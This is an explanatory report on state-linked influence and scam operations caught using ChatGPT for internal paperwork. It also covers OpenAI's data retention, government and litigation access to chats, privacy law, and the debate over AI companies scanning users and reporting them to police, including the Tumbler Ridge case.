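The operators of "Peer Review", who were probably in China, had ChatGPT write what OpenAI took to be sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, this tool searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for content such as calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests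 in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of this, and anyone selling such a tool has an obvious reason to invent important customers.

One account in the group also had ChatGPT debug code that seemed intended to run the tool. The code mostly relied on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. It is better evidence than the pitches, because people rarely debug software they don't intend to build, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the code. The same account wrote an end-of-year performance review whose author claimed to have produced phishing emails for unnamed clients in China.

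In October 2025 OpenAI reported a similar product, a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms, including Reddit and TikTok, for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. A user asked ChatGPT for promotional materials and project plans for the probe, supposedly for a government client, but did not ask it to do any monitoring. OpenAI could not tell whether a Chinese government body had used the probe. Like the proposal for a tool to warn of Uyghurs' travel, the plans show what somebody hoped to sell or build, but they do not show that a surveillance system exists.

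The pitch in the "High Five" case was easier to check. Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to promote its own covert work. It said it had created five TikTok channels to support President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and OpenAI found them, each with between 6,000 and 12,000 followers. The company had told the truth about the channels, but most of the comments it posted there and on Facebook received no response.

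Rybar's sales documents were more ambitious. Besides running accounts on X and Telegram, the network offered clients an "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a set of accounts to amplify them. In a separate proposal, apparently for interfering in an African election, the user described recruiting local agents and organising large events. Another prompt outlined a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. OpenAI found no trace of these plans being carried out, possibly because nobody had bought them yet.

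### Reports to superiors

"Sneer Review" is the closest earlier parallel to the Chinese law enforcement user's case. The network wrote comments attacking a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Communist Party, then wrote an article claiming that the game had provoked a backlash. Its performance review described how staff had set up and run the operation, including timelines, target platforms and basic instructions to log in to each account and check that it worked. OpenAI found that the network's online behaviour closely followed these procedures.

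The link between the paperwork and the propaganda was stronger in that case than in February 2026, because the same group of ChatGPT accounts had produced both. OpenAI saw the network write 220 comments for one TikTok video smearing a Pakistani activist, and the video showed 199. In the February 2026 case, OpenAI had only the law enforcement user's reports and had to search for posts made with other tools.

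But better evidence about the posts did not settle who employed the operators. The network included the user who claimed to work for the Propaganda Department. It also wrote an essay, in the style of an official police document, about how public security staff should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. The essay points to a different employer, unless someone in the Propaganda Department wrote it for the police.

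The operators of the two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report also produced both propaganda and paperwork. In "Data Center Bandwagon", they posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. One of their work reports, on Facebook, recommended giving fake accounts believable daily lives, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. It also covered advertising and Facebook's system for reporting abuse. The report showed that the operators had planned these precautions, whereas an investigator who saw only the finished posts could have guessed at some of them.

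OpenAI did not name the technology company that probably employed these operators, or its provincial government clients. The operators used the same accounts to ask ChatGPT for public information about Teacher Li and for short insults to post at his team's X account. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him.

The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts criticised American trade and technology policy. Their users asked ChatGPT to edit work reports and assess the risks from protests, school bullying, crowds in Shanghai and complaints about the police. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood websites with comments. OpenAI thought this language fitted China's public security system but could not establish where the users worked. The users also asked ChatGPT to design a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". It wrote about 500 words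 on storing and managing the data but did not explain how to gather it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation without such reports. It began with AI-written posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The posts were enough to expose the institute, but OpenAI could not work out how the Russian operators were connected with it or with several real people who may have represented it in Israel. An internal report might have explained those connections.

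OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two operations that wrote internal reports. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its accounts mostly used ChatGPT to tell unspecified superiors about their work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). This makes the operation the nearest later parallel to the Chinese user's case.

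*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that the Russians seem to have controlled through an invented person. The centre hired people in Latin America, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. Much of what it published was therefore original human work, which a search for AI-written text would have missed.

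The operators had more success to report than the Chinese user did. They claimed that news outlets had repeated their false stories, and some of the stories did spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, as Antoniuk reports. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It is unclear who received the reports. OpenAI saw signs of a connection with La Compania, reportedly a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not attribute the campaign to any group.

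In the Iranian operation, the operators placed articles in about a dozen publications under the names of seven invented journalists. They too drafted internal reports, and OpenAI could not identify them or their organisation either.

### Documents for running the work

Staff have less reason to flatter anybody in documents they need to do their jobs. The "Date Bait" scammers produced daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, an estimate of how much they could take in a final payment. They also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of three departments. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. OpenAI reported that some workers there asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

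Such documents are good evidence of how an operation is organised, though the sums of money in them can be wrong. The Cambodian scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI wrote that it could not verify this, yet at the start of the same chapter it described the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month".

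Some of the paperwork comes from the instructions operators are given, as in another case in the February 2026 report. A user in Pakistan was helping to run a campaign in support of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The user asked ChatGPT to help carry out someone else's instructions, which called for 20 posts a day from every fake account and daily progress updates.

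### Why take the risk?

In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not determine why the Chinese operators had chosen American AI to write about American AI. Their reasons for putting their paperwork into ChatGPT are also a matter of inference.

Operators probably use ChatGPT for paperwork partly because their managers want reports on what they are doing. Someone who has to write an update every day or every month has a strong incentive to let a chatbot do the dull part. One Russian propagandist writing about Africa even pasted a manager's edits and detailed feedback into ChatGPT.

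Better drafting explains why people use AI, but not why a Chinese police employee would use ChatGPT, since Chinese models write good Chinese and the user said that teams in the province were already trying them. The Cambodian scammers had a clearer reason to use ChatGPT because their supervisors and workers spoke different languages.

Convenience may better explain why the Chinese user chose ChatGPT, since an employee who uses it privately saves time while the whole organisation bears the risk of exposure. A model on an office computer needs suitable equipment and somebody to set it up, and one team's experiment may not have given everyone access. The user may also have wanted to hide their AI use from a superior. OpenAI judged in October 2025 that the Chinese government-linked use it had seen was "individual rather than institutional", which fits either possibility.

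The user had put the hashtag in the status report, which gave investigators a way to connect the posts to this conversation. The user may have thought the risk was small because ChatGPT had not written the posts. A platform that removed a fake account would have found nothing in its posts that led back to the conversation.

These cases don't show that most operators are this careless, because OpenAI sees only people who use its models and chooses which cases to publish. Teams that write their reports by hand, or with a model on their own computers, do not appear in its findings.

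### What did the exposure change?

OpenAI banned the Chinese user's account and has not reported whether the user came back with another. Other operators have tried to return, including the people behind "High Five", who made several attempts after their ban. The Russian operation Stop News was using ChatGPT again in 2025, after OpenAI had exposed it in 2024. Its later accounts made fewer images and more scripts for short videos.

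It is harder to tell whether the exposure helped the dissidents. The requests to insult Teacher Li became public in June 2026, but OpenAI does not date them, so they may predate the February report. Graphika found a Spamouflage campaign against a Safeguard Defenders event in June and July, which is better evidence that harassment continued, though no public evidence links the campaign to the user's province.

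OpenAI told the relevant authorities about both of its October 2026 cases, according to Bot Mutiny. Its February report does not mention telling any authorities about the Chinese user, although the alleged impersonation of immigration officials would interest American police, who may have learned about it from the news.

Operators also learned from the exposure what to avoid. A careful team can do its paperwork with an open-weight model instead of ChatGPT. The model's developer can train it to refuse some requests before releasing it, but cannot later see a suspicious conversation or ban the person who wrote it. Users can also retrain the model to refuse less. If they run it on a rented computer, the company that owns the computer may still hold some evidence.

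Editing a status report is one of the easiest jobs to move from ChatGPT to a model on the operator's own computer, because it doesn't need a very capable model. The code in the "Peer Review" case, published a year before the Chinese user's, already used Ollama, a program for running models locally. Careful operators will therefore probably move their paperwork to where AI companies can't see it, if they haven't already.

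According to Bot Mutiny, the "Dark Clark" operators described something they claimed to have done in May 2026. If that claim came from one of their ChatGPT reports, they were still using ChatGPT for paperwork at least two months after the Chinese user's mistake had made international news. They may not have heard about it, or may have thought a VPN would protect them. If OpenAI publishes fewer such cases in future, it will be hard to know whether there are fewer operations or whether their staff have stopped using ChatGPT for paperwork.

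## Who can read a ChatGPT conversation?

Some OpenAI employees and contractors can read a ChatGPT conversation, and so can a government with a valid warrant. In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers may also gain access. How easily any of them can read it depends partly on the type of account, and OpenAI has not published which type the Chinese user had.

### From sending to deletion

When someone sends ChatGPT a message, OpenAI collects the text and any attached files. It also records the IP address, time, time zone and device type, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026), last updated in September.

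OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a saved chat stays on the company's systems until the user deletes it, even if it is archived. OpenAI can read the chats it stores. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipients can read a message. ChatGPT can't easily offer the same protection, because OpenAI's model receives the message and has to process the text to answer.

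In its privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its services for fraud, illegal activity and other misuse. Automated systems can flag an account for human reviewers, as in the case O'Leary described. On a help page about consumer accounts, OpenAI gives four reasons why authorised staff or contractors may look at what somebody wrote:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident
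- to help a user who has contacted support, or to fix a fault
- to handle legal matters
- to improve the models, unless the user has opted out

OpenAI investigated the Chinese user for abuse. Opting out of training would not have prevented the investigation, because users cannot turn off abuse investigations.

OpenAI logs every time someone opens user content, and limits access to people who need it for their work. These are sensible precautions against employee snooping, but outsiders can't check how well they work, and the help page doesn't say how many conversations people read. On the same page, OpenAI asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", advice the Chinese user didn't follow.

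Unless a user opts out, OpenAI may also use personal chats to train its models. More people may then read the text, because the company sends selected portions to contractors for annotation, which typically means labeling or rating examples.

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Files the user saved separately remain until the user deletes them. OpenAI may still keep text it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, and anything it needs for security or legal reasons. If it bans an account for breaking its rules, it may keep the account's data to protect its services, and its privacy policy sets no time limit for this.

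The 30-day rule already applied in 2025. If the Chinese user had deleted the plan against Takaichi on the day ChatGPT refused to help, OpenAI would normally have erased it by mid-November. OpenAI compared the plan with the later status report, so either the user had left it in the account or the investigators retrieved it before it was erased.

### Temporary chats, business accounts and zero retention

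The table gives the usual rules for each kind of use, including by other companies' software through the API.

| Kind of use | How long OpenAI keeps the text | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | No |
| Enterprise or Edu workspace | As long as the organisation chooses, then up to 30 days | Not by default |
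| API | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse, and longer for some features | Not by default |
| API with zero data retention | Not kept once the model has answered | Not by default |

A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for safety purposes. If someone used one to write a monthly status report, OpenAI could still have access to the report for about a month.

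On business accounts, an organisation's administrators may also be able to see what its staff write. An employee who wants to hide their use of AI from a superior therefore has a reason to use a personal account, though OpenAI's investigators can then read the conversations under the consumer rules.

Zero data retention is the strongest protection OpenAI offers, but customers need the company's approval to get it, and it has exceptions. OpenAI still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, according to *Your data*, a guide it publishes for developers. If the scan flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to check, because US law requires the company to report such material. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must warn the customer in writing, and may then keep and read any content that its software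 flags.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to look for misuse without reading customers' text (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Older safeguards for these customers checked each request separately, so they could miss a plan spread over several harmless-looking requests. The new software compares related requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any alert. The text stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems encrypted with keys the customer holds.

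Under this arrangement, OpenAI could hardly have investigated the Chinese operation as it did. Nimmo's team might have received an alert about an influence operation, but it could not have read the unusual hashtag or Hui Bo's name and searched for them online. The customer can choose to share its text with OpenAI, but a police unit running fake accounts would have no reason to.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, requires businesses that want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. Banks and hospitals may prefer OpenAI's zero-retention approach, but Anthropic's keeps data that investigators can read.

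### What governments can demand

Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), American authorities can get a user's name, email address or payment information with a subpoena, a formal demand that in many investigations doesn't need a judge's approval. They need a search warrant or its equivalent to get the conversations themselves. To get a warrant, police have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime.

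In an emergency, OpenAI may hand over data without a court order. It must believe that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is needed to prevent that harm. The police must explain why they don't have time to get a warrant. They can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek one, and then for another 90.

OpenAI tells users about a request before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the warning could endanger someone. If a court orders secrecy, the company notifies the user once the order expires.

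Authorities in other countries can sometimes send legal orders directly to OpenAI, which will comply only if doing so is consistent with US law and international human-rights norms. In other cases, the authorities have to go through a treaty or another channel between governments. Requests about users in most of Europe go to OpenAI's Irish company, which generally requires an order that a judge has authorised under Irish law. A demand from the Chinese police for a dissident's chats would presumably fail the human-rights test. OpenAI does not break down its request totals by country, so outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese police have made such a demand.

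A content request is a government's legal demand for what a user wrote. The table shows that the number of these requests has grown quickly, though it has no figures for the first half of 2025.

| Period | Content requests | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 8 | 29 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
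| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

In the first half of 2024, OpenAI disclosed content in response to six of the eight requests it received. In the second half, it did so for 10 of 13, which covered 17 accounts. A year later, it gave authorities content from 84 accounts in response to 62 of 75 requests. It disclosed data in only one out of ten emergency cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of requests for 2026 but not how many the company granted.

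These numbers are still small. About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, so 84 accounts amounted to roughly one in ten million. But the table leaves out national-security requests, some of which can also demand content. US law lets companies report these only in broad ranges, and OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025. The true number of demands for content could therefore be several times the published one.

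OpenAI discloses far more material through compulsory reports of child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. It sent more than 800 reports for every government request for content it received.

Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes about surveillance law at Stanford, predicted in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025) that more agencies would send requests to OpenAI once they learned it could supply chats. She was discussing the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data. An undercover agent had been talking online to the administrator of several child-abuse sites, who mentioned some of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers he got. The government then asked OpenAI to identify whoever had typed two of those prompts, and the company sent a spreadsheet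 of data.

Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly limited to one suspect. She worries about "reverse prompt warrants", which police would use to identify everyone who had typed a certain prompt. Police have served similar warrants on Google to find people who searched for a particular address, and the results can include a pizza delivery driver as easily as an arsonist. OpenAI's policy requires enough information to identify the accounts "unambiguously", but Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply this to a prompt that many people had used.

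She also asked what OpenAI could technically search for. That depends partly on the AI agents that Nimmo's team uses. A tool that can find a propaganda network could presumably also find everyone planning to attend a particular protest, and a government that knows about the tool may ask OpenAI for such a search.

### Why OpenAI needs no warrant

OpenAI's investigators read the Chinese user's reports without asking a judge. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies. The Supreme Court established this in *Burdeau v. McDowell* in 1921. Users also agree to OpenAI's terms when they open an account.

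A company can then give the police what it finds. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents did not need a warrant to look again at what the employees had seen. But if the police ask a company to search on their behalf, courts may treat the company as an agent of the government, in which case the Fourth Amendment applies to the search.

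The law is less settled when only software has examined a conversation. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system had matched a user's email attachments to known images of child abuse, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court in California ruled that an investigator should have obtained a warrant before opening them. Other appeals courts have ruled differently on similar searches. If the California court is right, police can more easily use a conversation that an OpenAI employee has read than one that only a program has flagged.

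The rules therefore depend on whether the authorities request the chats or OpenAI volunteers them. An American detective who asks for a suspect's chats needs a warrant. But under its privacy policy, OpenAI may share the same chats with the authorities, or with other companies, if it decides in its "sole discretion" that a user has broken the law or its terms. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what email providers and similar services can volunteer, but it is uncertain how far it covers chatbots.

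### What European law adds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart require a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists its legal bases for users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user to answer prompts. To monitor content, it relies on its legal obligations or, where it has none, on the "legitimate interests" of itself, other people and society.

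Legitimate interests are a flexible legal basis, but users have a right to object. If they do, the company has to stop processing their data unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh their interests. Someone running a network of fake accounts would probably lose such an objection, while a human-rights researcher whose notes about police harassment had set off an alert would have a better case. Europeans can also demand a copy of their data and complain to a regulator, which can fine the company.

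So European law allows OpenAI to scan chats and have people read them, but requires the company to justify doing so to an outside party. Some American states give their residents similar rights to see and delete their data, but the US has no general federal law of this kind. The Chinese user probably had no claim under the GDPR, because the user appears to have lived in China and their contract would have been with OpenAI's American company.

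### Lawsuits and the New York Times case

People in a private lawsuit can also demand chats. OpenAI (2026) says it accepts civil subpoenas issued by two courts in California, or issued elsewhere if a California court has endorsed them. The subpoena has to identify the account, for example by email address. Where the law allows, OpenAI tells the user before handing anything over. It may refuse if the person asking has not first tried to get the chats from their opponent, so a husband who wants his wife's chats for a divorce case would normally have to ask her first.

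The largest demand has come from news organisations suing OpenAI. The New York Times sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. The newspaper's lawyers wanted users' chats because the chats might show ChatGPT reproducing articles word for word.

They first asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that OpenAI did not tell users until 5 June, more than three weeks after its usual promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days had stopped applying.

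The order did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored. It ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). That October, the company said it would still hold some data from April to September in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The order had ended by the time the Chinese user asked for help against Takaichi, so it can't explain why OpenAI had those chats.

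The plaintiffs also wanted to read a sample of 20 million chats. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions that OpenAI holds, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), but almost all of it came from people with no connection to the case. The company had already resisted a demand for more than a billion chats. According to Digital Watch's *New York Times lawsuit prompts OpenAI to strengthen privacy protections*, it offered to run targeted searches instead, so that the plaintiffs would see only the chats that involved their work.

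Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She said the company had not explained why users' privacy was at risk when it would remove identifying details and a court order would restrict who could see the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). In December she refused to reconsider. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings, which he found "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

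Stein applied a lenient standard, so his decision does not show that he would have ordered the same thing himself. The safeguards are real, but removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous. Someone who has told ChatGPT about their illness, job and town may still be recognisable to people who know them.

In July 2026 the plaintiffs in the dispute over the logs asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chats and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI has told its users that the court made it keep too much.

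In early November, both sides in the copyright case were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI could lawfully use the articles without permission, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The Trump administration has backed OpenAI. A win for OpenAI on that question would not undo the rulings on the chats, which other litigants can cite when they ask for logs.

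### Are the chats privileged?

Courts cannot normally force someone to reveal what they told their lawyer in confidence when seeking legal advice. Conversations with doctors and therapists have similar, though often weaker, protection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting the order to keep deleted chats. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

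Many people tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell a professional, so the comparison has some merit. OpenAI would also benefit, because a privilege would help it resist demands like those of the New York Times. But a privilege usually only keeps conversations out of legal proceedings. It would not stop OpenAI from reading them, and it probably wouldn't have helped the Chinese user, since even attorney-client privilege does not cover advice sought to commit a crime.

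No such privilege exists yet, so people have tried to claim existing privileges for their chats. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, the defendant had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work on his defence after he learned that he was under investigation, and later gave the results to his lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the documents, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant had not been acting on his lawyers' instructions. Rakoff also held that the defendant could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users wrote and disclose it to others, including the authorities.

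OpenAI's consumer policy contains similar terms, so Rakoff's reasoning would probably apply to ChatGPT too. That reasoning also complicates Altman's proposal, because the more freely a company can read and share chats, the harder it is to argue that users write them in confidence.

A magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result the same month in the employment case *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who was representing herself, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and her former employer wanted to see the material. The judge refused, relying on a separate rule that protects documents people prepare for a lawsuit. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool rather than a person, so using it was not the same as showing her work to an opponent.

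Differences between the two cases help reconcile the decisions. The woman in Michigan was representing herself, whereas the defendant in New York had lawyers and used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that he might have ruled differently if the lawyers had told the defendant to use it. Neither ruling binds other courts.

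## Should AI companies investigate their users and publish what they find?

AI companies probably should investigate users and publish what they find in cases like this one, where a government was apparently harassing its critics in secret and hardly anybody else could have found out how. But OpenAI alone decides whose chats to read, what breaks its rules and how much to publish. An outside reviewer could check those decisions without stopping OpenAI from making them.

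Investigating a user, banning them, publishing the case and calling the police are separate steps, and a reason that justifies one may not justify another.

### The case for

The people the user wrote about have the most to gain from OpenAI's findings. Hui Bo could have seen that impostors were copying his X account, but not that somebody was reporting the impersonation as police work. He can now cite the findings if he asks X to reconsider the complaints against him. The findings would help more if OpenAI also warned the targets directly, which it does not mention doing.

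Publishing the findings lets other companies act on them. Now that X knows about the false complaints, it can search its records for abusive replies followed by a burst of complaints about what the target wrote back. Published findings also reach small forums that have no investigators of their own.

When companies publish what they find, the public learns how the operations work, including the parts that leave no trace online. A dissident who has read about operators posing as immigration officials may check with a lawyer before obeying someone who claims to be an official.

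The best argument for companies investigating their users is that no outside body can see the logs. A regulator can't ask for records of an operation it has never heard of, and the Chinese police are unlikely to investigate themselves. This is also a reason to publish, because if OpenAI had quietly banned the user, outsiders would have learned nothing about the operation and could not have questioned the company's judgement.

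### The case against

To find one police employee, OpenAI has to search the chats of many people who have done nothing wrong. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) points out that technology companies now handle almost everything people write, so a standard set for chatbots would presumably extend to email and stored documents. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he said people would be reluctant to have Google "actively monitor emails and report on them".

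Geist accepts that companies need to monitor their users and escalate some cases, but he objects to laws that would make them report more people to the police. The comparison with email also has limits, because an email provider only delivers a harassment report, whereas ChatGPT improved one. But people may tell a chatbot things they would never put in an email.

OpenAI's threat reports describe cases it believes it got right. They leave out users it banned by mistake and users whose chats an employee read and found harmless. Readers know that the team had identified 61 operations by June 2026, but not how many other people it wrongly suspected.

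The company also both investigates users and judges their cases. The investigators' colleagues check each case before a ban, but they work for the same company, which wrote the rules and may benefit from the publicity.

Publication exposes private text about other people as well as the user. OpenAI repeated the accusation against Wang Dan and described the arrest of a young woman over a single tweet, though neither of them had typed anything into the user's account. The user may also be at risk, even if it is hard to feel much sympathy for someone who polished reports on harassment. The user's superiors could probably identify the writer from the details OpenAI published, and the punishment for leaking police secrets in China could be severe.

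### How many innocent users would a scanner flag?

Even an accurate scanner flags mostly innocent people when the behaviour it looks for is rare. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The other numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 8,000 of those users, or one in 100,000, work on covert operations. A scanner catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. A second check keeps 95% of the flagged operators and clears 99% of the flagged innocent users. Investigators then look for public evidence. This step keeps 80% of the remaining operators and clears 99% of the remaining innocent users.

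| Stage | Covert operators | Innocent users | Operators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 8,000 | 799,992,000 | 0.001% |
| After the scan | 7,920 | 799,992 | 1% |
| After the second check | 7,524 | 8,000 | 48% |
| After the search for public evidence | 6,019 | 80 | 99% |

The scanner wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent users, but they outnumber the others so heavily that 99 out of every 100 people it flags are innocent. If employees did the second check at two minutes per account, it would take almost 27,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for nearly 700 people. They would spend most of that time reading the chats of innocent users. OpenAI can avoid much of this reading by giving the second check to AI agents.

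The last row is reassuring only if each stage's mistakes are independent of the others'. The scanner and the second check might both wrongly flag someone at Safeguard Defenders who pasted in notes about police harassment, and for the same reason. The search for public evidence might not clear them either, because the harassment really happened, and matching posts can confirm it without showing which side the writer is on.

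### Tumbler Ridge

On 24 February 2026, the day before OpenAI published the Chinese case, Canadian ministers met its executives to ask why it had not told the police about a different user. Earlier that month, that user had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, and employees reviewed and banned it. They did not contact the police because, as O'Leary told the Canadian government, they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The attacker then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

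The scanner worked, at least on the first account, so the argument is mostly about the threshold for calling the police. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and it may well not have been imminent in June. A rule that requires imminent danger will miss people who are dangerous but not about to act.

Under OpenAI's newer criteria, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will report them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the June account to the police. She also wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so part of the change seems to predate the killings, although The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* presented it as a plan made after the shooting. She did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed accounts it had banned under the old rule.

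After the shooting, the company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its software uses.

In the Chinese case, investigators asked what the user's colleagues had already done, and could look for the results online. The reviewers in June 2025 had to predict what one person might do, which they could not settle by searching public posts. If 10,000 users a year wrote something equally alarming and five of them went on to attack someone, reporting all 10,000 would lead the police to investigate 2,000 people for every attacker. Some would get help they needed, but a police visit can also harm someone in a mental-health crisis.

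British Columbia disputes that this was a hard decision. Its lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has yet tested the claim, but if it is true, the reviewers were right.

The conversations would help settle the matter, but in September the public still knew almost nothing about them. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* has since described a 90-page lawsuit that details some of them. Violent stories are hard to interpret as evidence because many people write them and very few of those people attack anyone.

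### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

The first lawsuits came within weeks. In March, the parents of a critically wounded girl alleged that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning a mass killing, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported.

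The province had announced in July that it would sue too, and on 21 September it said it had filed in a federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI had asked the court a week earlier to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the decision not to report the attacker was made in the United States.

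OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) cites an NPR count of more than 30 similar suits against OpenAI and other AI companies before September, over suicides, mass shootings and other harms. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

These suits give companies a reason to report too many people. Dozens of plaintiffs may sue a company that fails to report an attacker, but a user it wrongly reports may never find out why the police came.

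Critics of Canada's proposed online-safety law see a similar danger in it. An Epoch Times article on the law's AI provisions argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more chats and pass more of them to the police. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group that republished the article, had already warned that the proposals made after the shooting could bring private AI conversations under state surveillance (JCCF (2026)).

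Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), introduced in June as Bill C-34, would not require chatbot companies to call the police, so it is milder on this point than the criticism suggests. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would also have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how often they do so.

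But a chatbot can interrupt such users only if software checks what everyone writes, so the bill depends on some monitoring. It also allows for later, possibly stricter regulations on users who threaten violence. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, including 31 left to a commission that does not exist yet.

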